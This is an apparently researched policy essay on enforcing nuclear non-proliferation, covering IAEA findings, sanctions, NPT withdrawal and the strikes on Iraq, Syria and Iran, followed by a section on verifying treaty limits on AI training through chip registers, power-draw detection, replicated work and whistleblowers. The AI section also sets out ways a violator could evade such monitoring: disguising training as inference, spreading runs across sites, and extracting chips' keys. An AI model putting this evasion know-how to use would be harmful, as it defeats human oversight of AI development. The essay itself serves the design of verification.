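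American intelligence agencies concluded in October 2002 that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's analysts disagreed. The main evidence included aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for centrifuges. The IAEA examined the tubes and thought they were for artillery rockets, as Iraq claimed. In March 2003 the inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived programme.

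The United States, Britain and Spain sought a second resolution, but they did not have nine votes and France had threatened a veto. They withdrew the draft on 17 March and invaded three days later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

There was no need for haste, even by the American agencies' estimates. They thought Iraq would probably not have a weapon until 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained bomb material from abroad. Inspections had been under way for less than four months, and Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had asked for months more. Governments could have given him a year and still met the time condition by a wide margin. The risk of smuggled material justified watching Iraq's borders and suppliers closely, but it was a poor reason to stop inspections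 that might have detected the material.

The inspectors' judgment was not binding, and the veto denied the war the Council's approval but did not prevent it. A permanent member with enough power can act on its own judgment alone, and a cautious one can use the veto to protect a violator.

### Which violations lead to a response

By 2022 the Board had found states in non-compliance six times, according to VCDNP's count. An earlier Arms Control Association review of the first five cases found that no two were the same and that Board members had considered the particular circumstances of each. The table lists those six cases alongside South Korea's, in which the Board decided not to make a finding of non-compliance.

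| State | What it had done | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Built a large secret enrichment programme | Further Council demands, with sanctions already in force |
| Romania, 1992 | Separated 0.1 gram of plutonium under its former dictator | A report for information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | Hid plutonium and refused an inspection | A Council request, then no sanctions until 2006 |
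| Libya, 2004 | Bought centrifuges and a bomb design | A report for information, with praise for disclosure |
| South Korea, 2004 | Separated 0.7 gram of plutonium and enriched 0.2 gram of uranium | No finding of non-compliance |
| Iran, 2005 | Hid enrichment work for 18 years | Council sanctions from 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | Secretly built a reactor | No Council action |

Romania's scientists had separated less plutonium than South Korea's, so the size of the breach explains little of the difference in treatment. Romania's new government had itself asked for the inspection that exposed the old regime, so a finding of non-compliance did it no harm. South Korea was an American ally that had cooperated after disclosing its experiments, and the Board expressed "serious concern" without calling them non-compliance. Iranian officials have often cited this as a double standard. The different treatment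 is defensible if the aim is to stop bomb programmes, but it would have been easier to defend if the Board had found both states in non-compliance and then responded differently to each.

Libya committed one of the largest violations but escaped punishment because it gave up its programme. Syria's reactor was arguably more serious than much of what Iran had declared by 2005, but Russia and China had voted against the Board's referral of Syria to the Security Council, so sanctions had no prospect there. There are too few cases to separate the effects of cooperation, alliances and timing.

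In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 uses of economic sanctions and judged about a third to be at least partly successful. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest and about three times in ten when the aim was to weaken a country's military. The political scientist Robert Pape had reviewed the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five, because in many of the others force or some other cause could explain the outcome. Both findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop a nuclear programme with sanctions alone.

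Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argued that such counts miss the states that never started. Since the late 1970s, American law has threatened to cut off aid to countries that seek nuclear weapons. Miller found that states that depended heavily on the United States had mostly stopped trying, while the programmes that continued were in states with little to lose, such as Iran and North Korea. That fits the deterrence condition, and it means that sanctions are likely to look ineffective in the cases that reach the Council, because the states most vulnerable to them are rarely among those cases.

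### Leaving the treaty

A state under investigation can also leave the NPT by giving three months' notice under Article X. It must give its reasons to the other parties and the Security Council, but the treaty gives the Council no power to block the withdrawal. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the state's main safeguards agreement ends too, because it lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT.

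North Korea tested even these mild rules. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had suspended its first withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Many governments rejected this reasoning, but the parties have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a member. At their conferences, the chair has sometimes held North Korea's nameplate to avoid a decision on its membership.

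Goldschmidt proposed that the Council close the gap by adopting generic resolutions in advance, which would apply to any state the IAEA found in non-compliance. Such a state would have to give inspectors wider access and suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If it left the NPT, the Council would treat its withdrawal as a threat to peace, and its existing nuclear material and plants would stay under safeguards. States in good standing would lose nothing. The advantage is that Council members would agree on the rule before they knew which of their allies it might affect.

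The Council partly addressed withdrawal from the treaty in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in 2009. It affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving and promised to take up any withdrawal notice without delay. It also encouraged suppliers to write contracts that let them demand the return of nuclear equipment and material if the buyer leaves. These contracts don't require a Council vote, but a supplier has no obvious way to recover a reactor if the government refuses to return it.

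Many non-aligned countries oppose tighter withdrawal rules because they regard withdrawal as a sovereign right. They also object to new duties for states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. Amending Article X would require a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and the amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. Goldschmidt's proposal would be easier to adopt, but the Security Council has not adopted it, and a permanent member can still block it if it suspects the rule will be used against a friendly state.

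Even without new rules, the 90-day notice period has some value, because the state is still bound by the treaty and inspectors could use the time to measure all its material and check their seals. Other governments would then know what the state was taking out of the treaty. But if Iran gave notice while it still had uranium enriched to 60 per cent and working centrifuges, it could produce enough material for several bombs before the period ended. Inspectors would also have to find the uranium before they could measure it.

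## Stopping a programme by force, and what happens to inspection

An air force can destroy a nuclear plant in a night, whereas the Security Council took years to agree on sanctions against North Korea and Iran. Force can therefore shorten the response time in the time condition. But an attacker can destroy only what it has found and can reach, and the state it attacks may shut out the inspectors who would have noticed its next attempt to build a weapon.

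### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha. The reactor did not yet contain fuel, so the raid spread no radioactive material, but it killed ten Iraqis and a French engineer. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Israel had stopped Iraq from making plutonium for bombs. France never replaced the reactor.

In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to study the effects of the raid. She found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme beforehand, only scientists exploring options with little direction. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and IAEA inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons programme and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from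 detention to lead it.

Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who later defected, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Some of his other claims about Iraq proved wrong, but the inspectors who dismantled the programme in the 1990s also found that it had employed thousands. The programme relied on uranium enrichment, which was slower and more difficult than the plutonium route but much easier to hide, and inspectors missed it for nine years.

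Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway, and that a working reactor would have given him plutonium by the time he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is stronger on how the programme grew than on what Saddam would have done without the raid. But bombing the reactor did not remove the fuel France had already supplied, which was part of the material Iraq planned to divert in its 1990 crash programme.

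Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities since the Second World War in *Attacking the Atom* (2011). They found that attacks could delay a programme by destroying hard-to-replace equipment, and sometimes by making foreign suppliers more cautious. Most of the attacks took place during ongoing wars, so they are a limited guide to what a surprise attack in peacetime would achieve.

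### Syria's reactor and Iran's centrifuges

Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor in September 2007 had a better outcome. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined, partly because American intelligence had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel then destroyed the reactor but did not publicly admit it until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

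There is no evidence that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor. It had relied on North Korean help, and civil war broke out in 2011. A reactor is also a large, fixed target that takes years to replace, much as a big AI data centre would be.

However, Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building within weeks, so inspectors lost most of the evidence. After a single visit in June 2008, they could not return for 18 years. In September 2026 the British diplomat Sonia Farrey praised Syria's new government for helping to resolve questions that had been open for 15 years (Farrey, 2026). Syria helped because its regime had changed, and the air strike had not caused that change.

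Centrifuges are harder to eliminate, because a state can make more of them and install them elsewhere. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

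Iran did not expel the inspectors after Stuxnet, but it responded to later sabotage in more damaging ways. An explosion cut the power at Natanz on 11 April 2021, and within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. In June, an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged IAEA cameras. Iran removed them, said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used the cameras, and did not agree to replacements until December.

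### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. Its targets included enrichment plants and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States attacked Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, where it used 13-tonne bombs designed for deeply buried targets. The fighting stopped two days later.

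The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after another round of talks. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had attended those talks to advise on inspections. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The images also showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr. Intense fighting wound down in April.

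On 17 June, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum on what a final agreement should contain, including diluting Iran's enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to a Persian text of Grossi's November report (Tabnak (2026), *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*). Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told its Board that the United States had broken the memorandum by resuming its attacks (Najafi (2026), *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

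### How much the strikes destroyed

The United States and Israel argue that they destroyed the plants and delayed a bomb. Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a delay of a few months in a preliminary assessment that leaked within days. In July, the Pentagon said the delay was closer to two years.

There is good evidence that the damage was severe. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated that the June strikes had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iranian officials said Iran had stopped enriching uranium because of the damage. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild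 the bombed facilities. The second war probably did less damage, since Slattery and colleagues described American intelligence that showed only limited new damage.

Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the strikes. As the first strikes began, Iran told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60 per cent material is intact, and the agency has confirmed that Iran stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan (Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026)). Before the second war, satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the tunnel entrance.

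The estimates of delay differ partly because rebuilding an enrichment industry takes much longer than making one bomb from this 60 per cent enriched uranium. Enriching enough of it to weapons grade for one bomb takes about 62 units of separative work. At 1 unit a year each, 744 first-generation centrifuges could do that in a month. That is less than 4 per cent of the number the strikes are thought to have disabled, and a state using more advanced machines would need even fewer.

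Iran would still need to have those machines, either kept or newly built, and to convert the enriched gas into metal. Conversion could be a serious obstacle because Israel bombed the conversion plant at Isfahan. But inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and cannot say how many machines it has. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) named a tunnel complex near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, as a possible place to rebuild.

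Even if the strikes delayed the programme a long time, losing the inspectors could cancel much of the gain. Suppose an attack lengthens a state's breakout time from one month to twelve, but also lengthens detection time from one week to ten months. Governments would then have two months to judge and respond, compared with about three weeks before the attack, so the eleven-month delay would give them only about five more weeks.

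### What inspectors can still see

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA stopped work when the bombing began and withdrew its staff for their safety. Under the Cairo agreement that September, Iran let inspectors return to undamaged sites, including the Tehran Research Reactor (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025)). It formally ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's Board passed another resolution against Iran.

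The IAEA halted its work again when the second war began. Since then its inspectors have returned only to Bushehr, in June, September and October 2026. According to Tabnak's text of the November report, Iran did not let them into the Tehran Research Reactor or a nearby laboratory, despite repeated requests.

In that report, dated 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. Inspectors had previously verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material. The remaining 8 kg was an estimate based on information from Iran and the plants' operating records.

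Grossi also wrote that the agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion. Inspectors would have to measure the stock again because continuity of knowledge is gone, though that is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. About 42 kg of 60 per cent uranium makes a significant quantity, so they would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the 440.9 kg to rule out that one bomb's worth was missing. That could be hard if the bombing buried containers or broke them open.

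Inspectors have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first (CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says it was also attacked.

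### Who is to blame for the loss of inspection

Western governments blame Iran's refusal to cooperate. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). They say there is no technical reason why inspectors cannot enter the damaged plants, and that the safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026) presented their joint case in September and noted that Iran had not even given the location of the Isfahan plant. The three European governments told the Board in March that they took no part in the 2026 strikes (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran*, 2026).

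Najafi replied that Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not carry them out under attack, and that the IAEA had itself withdrawn for safety reasons. He cited the law of treaties, which allows a state to suspend an obligation if performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He also pointed out that the IAEA had never reported the diversion of even a gram of Iranian material.

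In August, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, demanded an agreed protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In late November he added that the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should attack nuclear facilities, but Eslami wants him to condemn these attacks specifically.

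Iran also argues that inspections would help its enemies choose targets. Attacks followed IAEA findings in 2025 and 2026, and the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iranian officials said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised that his staff would try to protect confidential information, but Bloomberg, Reuters and the Associated Press saw his restricted November report on the day it came out.

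Iran is right that the attacks stopped inspections in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Its claim that access is impossible is a less convincing explanation for the long gap since then. The IAEA lists the Tehran Research Reactor among the facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect, yet Iran has kept inspectors out. It has let them into Bushehr, even though strikes hit that site in 2026. Najafi also cited treaty rules that international courts interpret narrowly.

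The argument about targeting is harder to dismiss. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to send a special report on the material at the bombed sites, which it could do without admitting any inspectors. But an accurate report would reveal where the uranium is, and the United States and Israel might then bomb that place. Iran would therefore have good reason to withhold the location whether or not it planned to build a weapon.

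### Is preventive force lawful?

The UN Charter prohibits force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Many governments also accept self-defence when an attack is imminent, but few accept preventive force against a danger that may be years away. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel and the United States claimed self-defence when they struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

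Supporters of preventive force say that once a state has enough material for a bomb, waiting until it is about to attack may be too late. But the public American assessment in 2025 was that Iran was not building a weapon. Past resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference describe any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities as a violation of the UN Charter, though Israel would dispute that Iran's facilities were peaceful.

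### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat of force is meant to make a state comply without force being used. Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that such a threat must come with a promise not to attack if the state complies. A government that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by complying.

The formula for false alarms in the inspection game can express this. Let $q_v$ be the chance of attack if a state violates the agreement and $q_c$ the chance if it complies. *A* is the loss from an attack, and *G* is the gain from a violation that escapes one. Complying is the better choice if

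$$(q_v-q_c)A > (1-q_v)G$$

Suppose *A* and *G* are equal. If a violator faces a 60 per cent chance of attack and a complying state a 10 per cent chance, the left side is 0.5*G* and the right side 0.4*G*, so the state complies. If the state comes to believe that it faces a 30 per cent chance of attack even when it complies, the left side falls to 0.3*G* and the state does better to cheat, although the threat against violators is as strong as before. Fear of attack may also increase *G*, because a bomb looks more valuable to a government that expects an invasion.

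Libya is the example that worries other governments. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea said at the time that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Measures that make a threat credible, such as moving forces into position, can make the promise of restraint less believable. Iran has particular reasons to doubt such a promise. The United States left the 2015 deal while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits, both wars began during negotiations, and Trump ended the 2026 memorandum after three weeks.

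Threats may still be useful. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in late 2003, mainly because of international pressure. The halt came a few months after the United States invaded Iraq. Libya also gave up its programme that year. Fear may have influenced both governments, but complying also seemed to offer them safety or economic benefits.

To be believable, a promise not to attack Iran would have to state exactly what Iran must do and how inspectors would confirm it. Every government that might attack would have to take part, because an American promise is worth much less if Israel remains free to bomb. The promise would also have to rule out attacks for other aims, because a ruler who thinks the real purpose is to overthrow him won't expect uranium concessions to protect him.

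The attackers need protection too, since Iran could use a promise not to attack it as cover for a secret programme. The promise could lapse if Iran expelled inspectors, refused access beyond a fixed deadline or enriched uranium above an agreed level. Governments would still disagree about whether Iran had done any of these things, but with agreed conditions Iran would at least have a way to avoid an attack.

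Iran and the United States each want the other to move first. Iran wants the American threat to end before normal inspections resume. According to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2026 that economic pressure was so great that military action was no longer needed. His statement falls well short of a promise not to attack.

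Grossi has urged Iran to take gradual steps towards normal inspections. Iran could start by readmitting inspectors to the Tehran Research Reactor, whose location is already public, so a visit would reveal no new target. In return, the United States and Israel could promise not to attack any site while inspectors had regular access to it. Later revealing where its 60 per cent uranium was would be riskier for Iran, so it would probably want to see that promise kept for some time first.

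## Detecting prohibited AI development

AI companies train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Many proposals for limiting advanced AI would monitor these chips, much as the IAEA monitors uranium and plutonium. No international agreement does this yet, so the evidence on whether it would work comes from feasibility studies and laboratory tests.

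### Chips compared with bomb material

| Property | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A few kilograms matter, and states guard most of it | Thousands of chips matter, out of millions sold each year |
| Suppliers | A small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants | Fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced chips |
| Visibility of plants | A centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary building | A large data centre uses tens of megawatts but looks like other data centres |
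| Measurement | Radiation reveals the type and often the amount | Chips have serial numbers but give off nothing distinctive |
| Civilian use | Little for highly enriched uranium, some for plutonium | The same chips serve commerce, science and the military |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the file can copy a trained model |

Monitoring AI development most resembles nuclear monitoring at the chip factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chip factories depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. They think that tracking such equipment could probably prevent secret chip production for years. A state can mine its own uranium and build its own centrifuges, as Iran did, but no state can yet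 make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails once a model has been trained, because its weights can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, puts the price of a drive that size at $90. Recovering stolen plutonium prevents a bomb, but inspectors who recover a drive can't know how many copies exist, so they need to find a prohibited training run before it finishes.

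Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from counting nuclear material. Diverted plutonium will be missing at the next stocktaking, but a chip used for prohibited AI development is still in its rack afterwards. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because inspectors need to know how they have been used as well as where they are.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not much alike, since finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This responds to critics' frequent objection that the technologies are too different for the comparison to help.

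Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check, but nobody has a comparable test that shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A limit on the size of training runs partly avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to count operations. However, size is a rough measure of danger, and a large run may produce a harmless model.

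### A sample rule

A treaty could require states to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and to let inspectors monitor it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above the same threshold.

The treaty would also have to say which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, considers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could also be used to violate such a treaty.

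Nvidia's H100, which many AI companies bought from 2023 onwards, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in a number format common in training. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed, one chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 100,000 chips for 29 days. Newer chips are faster, so a state would need fewer of them.

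These are breakout times for a state that already has the chips. With 100,000 of them, it could finish between two quarterly inspections.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A violator will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations at known sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, a well-informed violator will build a hidden site and face a 30 per cent risk of being caught.

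### Finding the chips

A register would record each chip when it leaves the factory, and owners would report whenever they sold, moved or scrapped one. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips' serial numbers against the register. Scher and Thiergart estimate that both the register and the inspections could be ready within a year.

Inspectors need to check only a small random sample of the chips on a register, because anyone diverting enough for a large training run would have to take many. If 29,000 of two million registered chips had disappeared, inspectors who looked for 207 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Some chips would also be missing for innocent reasons, such as breakdowns and clerical errors. With 0.5 per cent of the register missing for such reasons, a sample of 1,000 would include about 5 missing chips if none had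 been diverted and about 20 if 29,000 had.

This works only for registered chips, and companies have already sold millions. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped half a million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. The 29,000 needed for the sample violation are less than 2 per cent of the 2024 figure. Governments could trace many unregistered chips through sales records, but a state that planned to cheat would have a strong incentive to under-report its stock before the treaty took effect. The problem shrinks as newer chips make up more of the world's computing power, but Scher and Thiergart think it would take more than a year for a new generation to make up a large part of the total.

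A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. Each chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, and the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take two to four years to get ready, and they doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a determined state.

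Electricity use is another clue. With their servers and cooling, 29,000 H100s would use roughly 40 megawatts, more than a thousand times the average power that modern centrifuges need to enrich one bomb's worth of uranium in a year. But an AI data centre would be hard to distinguish by satellite from an ordinary one or from another industrial building. Scher and Thiergart think a search for hidden data centres might work if the treaty covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips. For smaller sites, they would rely mainly on tracking the chips.

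Inspectors could start visiting known sites soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready for use but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video tours in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. The paper suggests using export controls to test such methods before a treaty depends on them.

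*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, argues more optimistically that inspectors working alongside data centre staff could make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as an aircraft taking off in view of air-traffic control. That is plausible for sites where inspectors are present every day, but it gives little assurance about sites they don't know exist, which is where the IAEA's inspectors failed in Iraq.

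### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who have found the chips still need to know how the operator uses them. The operator could keep a record of each job, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random and repeat the work on computers that both sides trust. If the results match the saved weights, the recorded work probably took place.

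Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the operator has falsified the records for 10 per cent of them. Inspectors who repeated 29 intervals would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, using about 3 per cent of the original run's computation. If only 1 per cent were false, they would have to repeat 258 for the same chance.

Results may also fail to match even when the operator is honest, because chips can add numbers in different orders and round differently. Baker and colleagues suggest ways around this for finished models, such as recording the seeds used for random choices and using whole-number arithmetic. They also warn that a dishonest operator might fabricate records of work it never did, so inspectors would need further tests. Scher and Thiergart call building a data centre that rival states would both trust "a tall order".

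Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work happened. To detect undeclared work, inspectors have to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done. Inspectors at plutonium plants do the same kind of accounting and face the same problem of measurement error. If inspectors could account for the work of one million chips to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty would equal the work of 50,000 chips, more than the sample violation needs. To detect it, they would have to reduce the error to below 3 per cent.

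Power meters might help detect AI training, because it draws electricity in a different pattern from other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers measured a single Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. They could separate training, inference (the use of a finished model) and other work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, none of which it had seen before, but less under the fourth.

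These are good results, but a 3 per cent error rate on five-second recordings would mean about 500 mistakes per chip every day. Inspectors would have to combine many readings before raising an alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a statistical test that limits the risk of a false alarm however often inspectors check the data. Over a long run, the test caught most cases of training hidden in declared inference within a day. If a training run takes 29 days, detection within a day would leave four weeks for judgment and response.

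The test covered training in which the chips work in sync, and other methods may leave a fainter pattern. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) also notes that a power meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared work took place. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses how to compare a chip's electrical current with a specific declaration.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Groups of chips in these runs usually have to keep exchanging large amounts of data so that they all update the same model. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but slow ones to the outside.

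If the outside connection carried one megabyte a second, a group could still send out more than 150,000 words of text a second. But one full update for a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than two days to send, and a large training run needs thousands of updates. Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. However, the limit would also slow lawful work with images and video, and training methods that exchange less data would make it less effective.

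The chips might also monitor themselves. A chip with suitable security features would run only approved basic software and sign a record of each job. Some current chips have early versions of these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in confidential tests of AI models. Baker and colleagues doubt that the features could withstand a state that has the chips in its own buildings, since researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections. If software could not fix a flaw in the hardware, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

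Scher and Thiergart would instead put a separate security processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if someone opens it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They expect AI chips with equally strong built-in protection to take three to five years.

### People who might talk

A large training run involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. With 30 people it would be 26 per cent.

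The assumption that employees would decide independently whether to report a violation is optimistic. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and fear might silence all of them. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, so that talking to one would not single anyone out. They also expect AI systems to take over more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could report. Builders, electricians and suppliers would still know that a data centre existed, though probably not what it was for.

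Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the host state's permission. Their record in nuclear cases is mixed, but they found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant and Syria's reactor when inspectors had not.

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each of which they think could eventually check compliance on its own:

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
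|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | False records and undeclared work | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeated samples of work | More computing than the operator declared | Laboratory tests, with no trusted data centre for repeating work |
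| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what a site does | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use |

If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch 88 per cent of violations. The three layers that rely on people would alone catch 66 per cent. But a cheating government would try to defeat every layer at once, so the true figures would probably be lower.

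Scher and Thiergart argue that cameras, seals and chip counts could make up for some of the missing technology if governments let inspectors into their data centres. In 2024 they estimated that, with strong government support, jointly guarded entrances would take under two years and chips that reveal tampering one to five years. The power meter tests of 2026 are progress on one part of the problem, but they involved only one chip, and monitoring a hostile state's data centres would be much harder.

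### Why a fixed limit weakens

Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might be able to carry out a large training run together. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/1,600 of the sample limit. But Prime Intellect worked over the public internet, whereas a state could build fast private connections between its sites and accept a less efficient run. Tracking chips would still help, since the sites would need about as many in total as a single site would, but exempting small data centres would become risky.

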